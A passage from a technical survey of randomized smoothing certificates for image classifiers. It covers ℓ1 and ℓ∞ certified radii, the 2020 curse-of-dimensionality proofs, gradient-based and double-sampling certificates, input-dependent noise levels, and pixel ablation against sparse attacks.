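### ℓ1 certification since 2021

The exact method is probably the best default for images, since it is faster than sampling and gives a stronger guarantee. Its lead is less clear on ImageNet, where Levine and Feizi tested only three noise levels. Their method beat uniform noise at each, but Yang and colleagues had searched more widely to get the 55% they reported at radius 1.0. When Levine and Feizi published, it was an open question whether a similar scheme could work for other ℓp norms.

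The main later advance improves the certificate without changing the classifier or the noise. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) point out that the earlier formulas also cover images with pixel values below 0 or above 1, which anyone could detect and reject. Excluding these images gave significantly larger ℓ1 certificates. With uniform noise at σ = 3.5, for example, an ℓ1 change of 4 concentrated in one pixel value could shift 33% of the vote. But a pixel value can change by at most 1, so the adversary has to spread the change over at least four values, which can shift at most 29%.

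## 2020: proofs that certified radii shrink in high dimensions

By the end of 2019, researchers could certify classifiers against ℓ2 changes with Gaussian noise and against ℓ1 changes with Laplace or uniform noise. They had no comparable method for ℓ∞, the standard norm in work on attacks. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the adversary change every colour value in an image by up to eight levels. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees for other norms, and according to Yang and colleagues, many people expected this to work for ℓ∞. In February 2020, three groups independently published proofs that it would not work, at least for certificates that use only the class probabilities.

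### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ change of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, reached when all d numbers in the input change by ε. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For Gaussian noise, no larger ℓ∞ radius can be certified from p_A, because the ℓ2 certificate is tight in every direction, including the one that changes every number equally.

For r = 1, the ℓ∞ radius is about 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) and 0.66/255 on ImageNet (d = 150,528), which is less than one level of an 8-bit image. Turning the formula round gives the ℓ2 radius that each ℓ∞ limit requires:

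| ℓ∞ change | ℓ2 radius, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

At radius 3.0, the best of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 12%. With 100,000 samples, certifying a radius of 12.17 requires a σ of at least 3.2, and accuracy without an adversary had already dropped to 44% at σ = 1.

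The same conversion works for every p above 2. The ℓ2 norm of a change is at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) times its ℓp norm, so an ℓ2 radius of r gives an ℓp radius of r/d^(1/2 − 1/p). The exponent is 0 for ℓ2, ¼ for ℓ4 and ½ for ℓ∞. This left open whether some other noise would avoid the loss.

### A classifier that adds up the pixels

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) ruled this out for noise drawn independently for each coordinate from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. A certificate based on p_A has to hold for every base classifier with that p_A, so finding one such classifier that a small change can fool is enough to limit the certified radius.

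Let S be the sum of the d noise values. It is symmetric around 0 and has variance dσ². With two classes and continuous noise, the proof goes as follows:

1. The base classifier adds up all the numbers in its input. It returns A if the total exceeds that of the clean image x by at most t, and B otherwise. On noisy copies of x, it returns A whenever S ≤ t. Choose t so that this has probability p_A.
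2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ dσ²/t². By symmetry, at most half of this lies above t, so 1 − p_A ≤ dσ²/(2t²). Hence t ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)).
3. The adversary adds t/d to every number. The total rises by t, so the classifier now returns A only when S ≤ 0, which has probability ½. A has lost its majority.
4. The ℓp norm of this change is (t/d) · d^(1/p). Substituting the bound on t gives

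R_p ≤ σ / (√(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

For p above 2, this shrinks at the same rate as the Gaussian radius. The noise values partly cancel in the sum, so its spread grows only in proportion to √d, while the adversary's changes all add up and shift the sum in proportion to d. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a similar explanation of adversarial examples in 2014.

The bound from Chebyshev's inequality is loose. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 on CIFAR-10, it is 16/255, three times the 5.4/255 that Gaussian noise certifies. But the sum of thousands of independent draws is close to Gaussian for any ordinary noise distribution, so t is about σ√d · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the bound falls to roughly the Gaussian radius. At equal σ, other independent noise can therefore hardly beat Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ changes.

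The Chebyshev argument does not apply to noise with infinite variance. The sum of d draws from a Cauchy distribution, for example, spreads d times as widely as a single draw, which is enough to hide the adversary's change. But a base classifier could instead count how many numbers in a noisy copy of x are higher than they were in x. This count is d/2, give or take about √d/2. Raising every number by ε raises the count by about hεd, where h is the noise density at zero. An ε of order 1/(h√d) can therefore overturn the vote, so the radius still shrinks as 1/√d.

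### Noise with any shape

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption that the noise on each pixel is independent of the noise on the others. It derived how large the noise must be to guarantee, for any base classifier, a certified radius of ε at every input whose top class leads by more than δ.

The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. If the certificate holds for every base classifier, any permitted shift moves the noise distribution by a total variation distance of at most δ.

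In one dimension, if shifting the noise by a length a changes the probability of any event by at most δ, then no interval of length a can hold more than a share δ of the noise. For small δ, the noise must therefore spread over a range much longer than a. Blum and colleagues show that its mean square is at least a²(1 − δ)/(200δ²).

In d dimensions, they look at shifts towards the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which are its furthest points in ℓ2 distance. In two dimensions, (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) are two such shifts at right angles. In d dimensions, there are always at least d/2 shifts at right angles to each other with ℓ∞ norm ε and ℓ2 length at least ε√(d/2). The noise has to be spread out along each of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the contributions add up to a mean squared length of at least

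(ε²d²/800) · (1 − δ)/δ².

Dividing by d gives an average variance per coordinate proportional to d. Blum and colleagues show that the same rate applies to at least 99% of the coordinates, and that for other ℓp norms with p above 2 the variance grows as d^(1 − 2/p). Pixel values stay between fixed limits, so in high enough dimensions the noise drowns out the image. They conclude that Gaussian noise, with its certified ℓ2 radius divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius, is almost optimal for ℓ∞.

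The theorem shows how the required noise grows with dimension, but its constants are very loose. For ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5 on ImageNet, it requires a σ of at least about 0.6, while Gaussian noise needs about 18. Blum and colleagues didn't try to optimize the constants, so the theorem alone does not rule out a useful certificate at 8/255.

### The theorem of Yang and colleagues

A lower bound on the noise doesn't show whether a classifier can remain accurate under that much noise, so Yang and colleagues built an accuracy requirement into their theorem. They also covered a much wider range of methods by defining a "smoothing scheme" as any rule that assigns a probability distribution q_x to each input x. The distribution's width and shape can vary from one image to another.

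They call a scheme useful if it meets two conditions, for fixed numbers s and a:

- **Robustness:** if a base classifier returns a class with probability at least ½ + s under q_x, it returns that class with probability at least ½ under q_y, for every y within a distance ε of x.
- **Accuracy:** if x and y are at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier returns one of the classes with probabilities that differ by at least a between q_x and q_y.

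The second condition excludes schemes that add so much noise that all inputs look alike, since the vote would then be perfectly robust but useless.

A smoothing scheme can be seen as a map from images to probability distributions, with total variation as the distance between distributions. Robustness requires nearby images to have similar distributions, and accuracy requires distant images to have clearly different ones. So a useful scheme is roughly an embedding, a map that does not distort distances too much. Mathematicians already knew that a property called cotype limits such embeddings.

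Suppose some vectors in a space are each given a random sign and added up. The space's cotype-2 constant C is the smallest number for which the average length of the total is always at least 1/C times the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. If the vectors are the d coordinate directions, each of length 1, that square root is √d. In ℓ2, the total also has length √d, which is compatible with C = 1. In ℓ∞, the total always has length 1, so C is at least √d. For total variation distance, C stays bounded in any number of dimensions. An embedding of ℓ∞ into total variation distance therefore has to distort distances by a factor that grows like √d.

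By the theorem, if s is small enough compared with a, then ε is at most K/C, where K does not depend on the dimension d. For p above 2, C grows as d^(1/2 − 1/p). This gives the same rate that Kumar and colleagues found, but for every smoothing scheme. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the theorem implies only that the radius can't grow with d. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate for every p from 1 to ∞.

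The proof uses only the distances between the distributions q_x. It does not assume that q_y is a shifted copy of q_x, so it still applies when a different σ is chosen for each image.

Yang and colleagues proved the theorem for two classes. It also applies to the usual certificates for many classes, because these bound the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up separately. The researchers left open whether a certificate that made better use of the other classes could give larger radii.

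The paper describes the accuracy condition as very mild, since it allows any base classifier, but for ℓ∞ the condition is more demanding than that suggests. Two photographs that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are a distance of 1 apart in ℓ∞. A useful scheme has to keep them distinguishable, even though no practical image classifier needs to tell them apart.

### What the 2020 and 2021 results say about ℓ2

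None of these theorems shows that ℓ2 radii shrink when σ is fixed, and the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) shows that they don't have to. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, seem to say otherwise. They prove a limit on the ℓ2 radius for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, and summarize it as a radius that scales as 1/√d. The limit is

r < 5L/√d,

where L is the radius of a ball around the origin that holds a share p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of the noise.

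A version of Kumar and colleagues' proof that uses a random direction instead of the sum explains this. The component of a noise vector of length L along a random direction has a standard deviation of L/√d, so it almost never exceeds 5L/√d. Therefore, for some direction, a flat boundary 5L/√d from the input leaves at least a share p_A of the noise on the input's side. Moving the input 5L/√d in that direction puts it on the boundary, where the top class gets only half of the vote.

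But L usually grows with d too. For Gaussian noise, L is about σ√d, so the limit is close to 5σ in any high dimension. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the limit is 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet, compared with a certified radius of 1.16 on both. The limit shrinks only if the length of the noise stays fixed. The plot on Wu and colleagues' conference poster fixes it by setting σ = 1/√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites the limit as evidence that the ℓ2 radius diminishes as the dimension grows, but doesn't mention this condition.

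For ℓ2, Wu and colleagues add that no symmetric noise of a given length can certify a much larger radius than Gaussian noise. This limit holds unless p_A exceeds 1 − 5·10⁻⁷, and establishing such a high p_A at α = 0.001 would take about 14 million unanimous votes. They also extend the ℓp result to noise that is the same in every direction, even if its coordinates are not independent. On real data they find only a small gap between certified radii and their limits, and they argue that training on noisy images eases the limits in practice.

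*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) gives weaker evidence about large p. Hayes used generalized Gaussian noise, whose density falls off as e^(−|z/σ|^p) in each coordinate, and bounded the radius with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. As p grows, the certified radius goes to zero unless the noise grows without limit. However, this noise also approaches uniform noise, and the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and a shifted copy of it is infinite. The bound would therefore fail even in one dimension, where uniform noise does have a good certificate.

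In the same paper, Hayes gives a certified ℓ3 radius of 0.86 for CIFAR-10 with a noise scale of 1 and p_A = 0.99, but only for changes whose ℓ1 norm is also below 0.86. A change's ℓ1 norm is never smaller than its ℓ3 norm, so the certificate covers only an ℓ1 ball. For a full ℓ3 ball, the same formula gives a radius of about 0.007, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.37.

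### How far higher resolution helps

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise. Their argument implies that an image k times as wide and k times as high can have k times the σ and k times the ℓ2 radius. The certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same, because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, and √d also grows by a factor of k. For example, if CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, σ could rise from 0.5 to 3.5 and the ℓ2 radius from 1 to 7, but the ℓ∞ radius would still be 4.6/255.

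The argument holds more generally when the classes differ across many pixels. Two ImageNet-sized images that differ by 0.1 in every colour value are 38.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, so even with σ = 10 the best base classifier labels 97% of the noisy copies correctly. The certified ℓ2 radius is half the distance, or 19.4, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.05, about 13/255. No classifier could certify more for both images. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because noise this strong hides a difference in one colour value and so fails their accuracy condition.

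Real photographs fall somewhere between these cases. Enlarging an image adds no detail, but an ImageNet classifier often needs fine detail to tell its 1,000 classes apart, and noise destroys fine detail first. In the 2019 experiments, certified accuracy was 22% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 19% at radius 2.0 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 radius for a similar accuracy doubled while √d increased sevenfold, so the ℓ∞ radius dropped from 4.6/255 to 1.3/255. Some of this drop is probably due to the harder task rather than the dimension. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) goes further and says that certified ℓ2 radii do not increase at all on large datasets. Yang and colleagues found that ℓ1 radii were of the same order on both datasets. Higher resolution makes up for part of the loss, but in practice much less than Cohen and colleagues' argument allows.

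### Limits on certificates, not on classifiers

The proofs construct base classifiers that a certificate can't rule out, but they don't produce adversarial examples for any trained network. For example, one classifier might depend on the sum of all the colour values in an image, and another on just one of those values. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 on CIFAR-10, both have a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 and a certified ℓ∞ radius of 5.4/255. The ℓ∞ radius is exact for the first classifier. The second has a true ℓ∞ radius of 1.16, which is 55 times as large and exceeds the whole range of pixel values. Both classifiers have the same class probabilities, so we can't tell from these probabilities which of the two a neural network resembles more.

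Smoothing could also still certify small ℓ∞ radii on small images. Blum and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and reported the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 among methods without extra data. Since they trained with σ = 0.12, the predicted class needed about 99.985% of the vote to reach the required ℓ2 radius of 0.43. They doubted that smoothing could reach 70% certified accuracy even at this radius.

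The theorems don't apply to deterministic methods, which examine the network itself, or to smoothing certificates that use more than class probabilities. Yang and colleagues suggested using more than class probabilities, but the version they knew of was 100 times slower than ordinary certification. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, observed that researchers had explored the problem of dimension in depth but done little to solve it. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still described the standard certificate as the same function of one class probability and the size of the change for every model and input. Certificates of that kind remain subject to the 2020 limits.

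## 2020 to 2026: using more information and adapting the noise to the input

The 2020 theorems limit what anyone can certify from class probabilities alone. Later that year, two groups began measuring more about the classifier to try to rule out the worst cases on which those theorems rely. Other researchers kept the standard certificate but let the noise level σ vary by input. Varying σ can't overcome the ℓ∞ limit, but it might ease the trade-off between accuracy and large radii.

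### Measuring the gradient

The worst base classifier with a given p_A is a half-space, whose vote share changes as fast as Gaussian smoothing allows. If the vote share at x changes more slowly, the base classifier can't be a half-space, and the certified radius should be larger. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) independently worked out how much larger.

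The new worst case is a slab. The base classifier returns the top class between two parallel planes and some other class on both sides. Let a be the share of the noise that falls beyond the plane on the side away from the adversary's change. After a change of length r, the top class keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p_A) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ).

The length G of the vote share's gradient at x determines a through the equation

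φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p_A)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σG,

where φ is again the height of the standard bell curve. If G has its largest possible value, a is 0 and the slab is a half-space. If G is 0, the wrong classes have equal shares on the two sides, which gives the largest radius:

| p_A | Standard radius | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.80 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
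| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

The gradient can be zero even when the wrong classes don't surround x evenly. Two wrong regions on opposite sides of x can cancel each other's effect on the slope, so half of the misclassified noise can still lie in the direction of the attack. Because the bound is tight, Levine and colleagues called the modest gain a fundamental negative result.

Estimating the gradient also takes many samples. The base classifier returns only labels, so the gradient has to be estimated by averaging the noise vectors that produced the top class. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of samples needed to estimate the whole vector at 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the vector's length, and their estimator for it needs a number of samples proportional to √d. Even so, they used 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10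 image and found only a marginal gain in ℓ2 radius. With a less efficient estimator, Levine and colleagues needed 10 million samples to get significant gains on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

The gains were larger for ℓ1 changes and for changes to a single colour channel. The certified region is narrowest in the direction opposite to the gradient, so it is no longer a ball. An ℓ1 adversary does best by changing a single input value, but the gradient rarely points along a single coordinate. Uniform noise still certified more against ℓ1, but it does badly against ℓ2. The ℓ∞ certificate needs the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and estimating that sum again takes a number of samples proportional to d.

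Levine and colleagues also proposed dipole smoothing, which takes less computation because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on d. For each noisy copy x + ε, they also classify the mirror image x − ε. If both are wrong, the two errors lie on opposite sides of x, and no single change can move the input towards both. Suppose 10% of the votes are wrong. The radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ if every wrong vote has a wrong mirror image, and doesn't change if none has. The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were modest and were mostly on images with small radii.

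In theory, using higher derivatives could improve certificates much more. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a vote share under Gaussian noise equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all its derivatives at x determine its value at every other point. A certificate that used them all would be exact, and the 2020 limits would not apply to it. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the vote share has about 4.7 million second derivatives alone, and nobody has a practical way to estimate them with a guarantee.

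### Sampling from a second noise distribution

Linyi Li and colleagues took a different measurement in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (DSRS). The smoothed classifier still votes under one noise distribution P. For the certificate only, they also estimate q_A, the probability that the base classifier returns the same class under a second distribution Q. To test a change v, they look for the base classifier that does worst at x + v among all those that match both measurements:

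minimize E_P[h(ε + v)] subject to E_P[h(ε)] = p_A and E_Q[h(ε)] = q_A.

Here h(ε) is 1 if the base classifier returns the top class at x + ε and 0 otherwise, though the optimization also allows values in between. If the minimum is above ½, v can't change the prediction. Without the second constraint, this is the Neyman–Pearson problem behind the standard certificate.

The problem is a linear program with infinitely many variables, one for each point in space. Its solution still has a simple form. If p and q are the densities of P and Q, the worst classifier returns the top class wherever

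p(ε − v) < λ₁p(ε) + λ₂q(ε),

and the two constraints fix the numbers λ₁ and λ₂. A computer finds them by binary search and one-dimensional integration. On ImageNet this added about 3 seconds to roughly 200 seconds of sampling. Each probability gets half of the 100,000 samples and half of the failure probability α.

On ImageNet, Q is P with the longest noise vectors cut off. A half-space with p_A = 0.99 has a boundary only 2.33σ from x, so it misclassifies x under some short noise vectors as well as long ones. If q_A is nearly 1, the classifier can't be this half-space.

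This doesn't work well with Gaussian noise, because nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length. DSRS therefore uses a generalized Gaussian, with density proportional to ‖ε‖^(−2k) · e^(−‖ε‖²/(2s²)), where s is set so that the mean squared length is still σ²d. With k just below d/2, the length varies much more. In the ImageNet experiments, the standard deviation of the squared length is 50% of its mean, compared with 0.4% for Gaussian noise.

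### The concentration assumption

Linyi Li and colleagues proved that DSRS can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d once d is large enough. This implies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, about 2.6/255 for σ = 0.5, which does not shrink as d grows and so avoids the curse of dimensionality. The theorem assumes "concentration", meaning that the base classifier makes no errors on noise vectors shorter than a length T, except on a set of probability zero. A fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors are shorter than T, so T is close to σ√d in high dimensions.

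The proof relies on the skewed distribution of the generalized noise's squared length, whose median is below its mean of σ²d. More than half of the noise vectors are therefore shorter than T. In high dimensions, v is nearly perpendicular to almost every noise vector, so moving the input by v adds about ‖v‖² to the squared length. The top class keeps its majority as long as the median plus ‖v‖² stays below T². For the noise used on ImageNet, this allows ‖v‖ to be up to about 0.29σ√d, so the constant 0.02 is conservative.

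Taken literally, the assumption is far stronger than the conclusion, because it requires the base classifier to make almost no errors in a ball whose radius is about 50 times the radius the theorem guarantees. For ImageNet and σ = 0.5, that ball has a radius of about 194. Two photographs whose colour values all differ by 0.5, half of the full range, are 194 apart. The ball around one photograph therefore contains most other photographs, and no useful classifier can give nearly all of them the same label.

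Real networks might still meet the assumption approximately. Linyi Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of a network by Salman and colleagues against the length of the noise for 100 ImageNet images. They concluded that concentration may hold for a significant portion of the images. But sampling can't rule out rare errors. After 50,000 unanimous votes, up to 0.015% of the noise could still be misclassified, and under Gaussian noise a flat boundary only 3.6σ from the image would cut off about that much. When Li and colleagues allowed for sampling error in simulations, the certified radius soon stopped growing with √d, though DSRS still certified more than the standard method.

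In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) replace the square in the generalized Gaussian's exponent with another power, η. The best choice of η depends on whether concentration holds. A smaller η improves the constant in front of √d if it does, while a larger η gives better certified accuracy if it does not. They report gains of up to 6.4 percentage points over the original DSRS on ImageNet.

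### What double sampling achieved

With the generalized noise and the same trained networks, DSRS gave higher certified accuracy than the standard certificate at almost every radius. For networks with plain noise training, it raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST.

However, Linyi Li and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training and the standard certificate did as well or slightly better. A reproduction by Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, shows the size of the difference. Their CIFAR-10 results came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, and they confirmed that DSRS improves on the standard certificate under generalized noise. They lacked the computing power to try ImageNet. They also ran both certificates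 under Gaussian noise, where DSRS matched the standard certificate or fell slightly behind. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, in per cent and with σ = 0.5, were:

| Training | Generalized noise, standard certificate | Generalized noise, DSRS | Gaussian noise, standard certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| Consistency | 18.9 | 21.1 | 25.2 |
| SmoothMix | 17.7 | 20.3 | 25.5 |

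DSRS makes up for only part of the loss caused by changing the noise. "Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing" suggests that training methods designed for DSRS could close the gap, since all existing methods were designed for the standard certificate.

A third or fourth noise distribution would supply more information. In 2022, Raphael Ettedgui and colleagues proved that measurements under enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the optimal one, meaning the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The intuition is that dividing the space around x into tiny cells and measuring how often the base classifier returns each class in each cell would reveal its decision regions almost exactly. But even with only two cells per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 cells, too many to measure. Linyi Li and colleagues had shown that for two classes, a single extra distribution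 is enough if it covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of them, but finding that distribution requires already knowing the region.

### Why σ cannot simply vary

A single σ suits few images, because those near a decision boundary need little noise, while those far from one could have a much larger radius with more noise. Several papers from 2020 and 2021, including one by Motasem Alfarra and colleagues, therefore chose the best σ for each image and reported the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

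The reported radius is wrong because the proof compares votes at x and x + v under the same noise. For example, a base classifier might return A within a distance of 28.53 from a CIFAR-10 image x and B everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, about 99% of the noise vectors are shorter than that, so A wins the vote and the formula gives a radius of 1.16. If an adversary then moves the image by a tiny amount, to a point where the defender's rule chooses σ = 0.53, the typical noise vector has a length of 29.4. Only about 1% of the noisy copies then land within 28.53 of x, and the prediction changes to B.

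Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) proved that such examples are the worst possible. When σ differs between two points, the worst base classifier has a decision region that is a ball instead of a half-space, and in high dimensions a small difference in σ determines whether most of the noise falls inside or outside it. With p_A = 0.99, a neighbouring point can't be certified, however close it is, if its σ is lower by more than 7.6% on MNIST, 3.9% on CIFAR-10 or 0.5% on ImageNet. The permitted difference shrinks roughly as 1/√d and is smaller for points further away. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that the published results of Alfarra and others could not be trusted.

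The paper's own remedy is to let σ vary very slowly. It sets σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, and moving the image by a distance of 1 changes σ by at most 1% or 2%. The certificate then assumes the worst σ that this limit allows at each distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this method certified more images than a constant σ did at the small noise levels 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop in certified accuracy that sampling causes at large radii. At 0.5 it was generally worse. Accuracy without an adversary didn't change significantly. Numerical problems kept the method from running on ImageNet.

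The alternative is to keep σ constant within regions. Lei Wang and colleagues divide the input space into balls and give each ball its own σ, and Alfarra and colleagues later adopted a similar scheme to repair their certificates. The system creates these regions as test inputs arrive and has to store them. A prediction can therefore depend on earlier inputs, and two copies of the same classifier might disagree if they received their inputs in a different order. The scheme also rules out processing inputs in parallel.

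### Certifying the choice of noise

In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev found a way to keep σ locally constant without storing anything. A second smoothed classifier, which itself always uses σ = 1.0, chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The standard certificate for this classifier gives a radius R_σ within which its choice can't change.

Their theorem says that if σ is constant within R_σ of x, and the main classifier with that σ has a certified radius of R_c, then the prediction stays the same at every distance below

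min(R_σ, R_c).

This follows almost directly from the standard certificate, since inside the smaller ball the system is an ordinary smoothed classifier with one fixed σ. It doesn't contradict the limits of Súkeník and colleagues, because σ never varies inside the certified region. Inputs close to a point where the choice of σ changes get a small R_σ.

Both radii come from sampling, so either could be wrong. Sun and colleagues allow each a failure probability of α/2. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is then at most α, even if the two estimates share noise samples. The stricter limits reduce the radius only slightly, for example from 2.290 to 2.288 for a 99% vote with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

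The second classifier is trained to predict which σ gives each training image the largest radius. Its targets are soft, so the loss penalizes a slightly worse σ less than one that leaves no certificate. The main classifier, which cleans each image with a diffusion model before labelling it, is also fine-tuned on the chosen noise levels.

Sun and colleagues stress their gains over a 2023 method by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, which uses the largest σ that yields a certificate. Those gains reach 20% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on ImageNet, in relative terms. The absolute certified accuracies, in per cent, are less flattering. On CIFAR-10 they were:

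| CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Jeong and Shin | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

On ImageNet, where the choice was between 0.5 and 1.0, they were:

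| ImageNet | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Jeong and Shin | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Even without fine-tuning, the classifier with fixed σ = 0.5 did better than the new method on ImageNet at every radius up to 1.5, and the one with σ = 1.0 did better at 2.0. The new method's advantage is that a single system gives useful certificates at both small and large radii. For one particular radius, a well-chosen fixed σ is probably still better.

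Mistakes in choosing σ account for some of the loss. Without fine-tuning, removing σ = 1.0 from the options on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy at radius 0 from 69.3% to 78.4% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 48.4%. It also left no certificates at radius 1.75 or above.

### Smoothing parts of the image, or in several steps

Song Xia and colleagues gave the name Dual Randomized Smoothing to an unrelated method in 2024. They downsample an image into two smaller ones, smooth each separately and combine the results. Suppose there are two classes, the system adds up the two vote shares, and the top class has shares p₁ and p₂. An adversary with a total budget of r has to divide it between the sub-images, and the top class is safe as long as

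r < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))/√2.

If each sub-image gets the same vote share as the whole image would, the radius is √2 times the standard one. A linear classifier that uses all pixels equally gains nothing, because its vote share is lower on each half of the pixels. The radius should grow for photographs, since neighbouring pixels are similar and half of them contain nearly as much information as all of them. The improvement is a constant factor, though. Xia and colleagues' upper limit on the radius is proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n for sub-images with m and n numbers, which still shrinks as 1/√d when the halves are equal.

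Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues instead project the image onto a small number of directions that capture most of the variation in the data, and add noise only there. Changes perpendicular to those directions don't affect the prediction, so the certified region has a very large volume, but at its narrowest it still extends only as far as an ordinary ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ problem remains if the projection preserves an image's average brightness, because an adversary who brightens every pixel by ε still moves the projected image by ε√d.

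In 2024, Saiyue Lyu and colleagues, including Mathias Lécuyer of PixelDP, returned to differential privacy to certify defences with several steps. In their method, a first network looks at a noisy copy of the image and decides which parts matter. A second network then classifies another noisy copy with the rest masked out. Privacy theory allows the second step to depend on the first step's output, and the two steps together give the same protection as a single one with noise level σ if

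1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

For σ = 0.5, each step could use noise of 0.71. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, an ℓ∞ adversary can move the remaining image only half as far in ℓ2 distance, so the second step needs only half as much noise, 0.35. Masking doesn't reduce the noise needed against an ℓ2 adversary, who could put the whole change into the unmasked part. The method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 1 to 1.6 percentage points.

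## 2019 to 2026: changed pixels, words, graph edges, rotations and training data

Gaussian noise works well against an adversary who makes small changes to many numbers. Other adversaries might completely change a few pixels, put a sticker on a road sign, swap words in a review, add fake links to a social network, rotate a photograph or tamper with the training data. From 2019, researchers found certificates for these cases by randomizing whatever the adversary can change. Many of the proofs are simpler than the Gaussian one because they depend only on the probability that the randomization removes the adversary's change entirely.

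### Hiding most of the pixels

An ℓ0 adversary can give a few pixels any value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing r values moves the image by up to √r in ℓ2 distance, so a certificate from Gaussian noise needs a radius of about 2.65 to cover just seven changed values.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise to them. For each vote, they choose k of the image's d pixels at random, and the base classifier sees only those. Suppose the adversary changes ρ pixels. If none of them is among the k visible pixels, the base classifier receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. So no class's share of the vote can change by more than the probability of seeing at least one changed pixel, which is

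Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The prediction is safe if p_A − Δ > ½.

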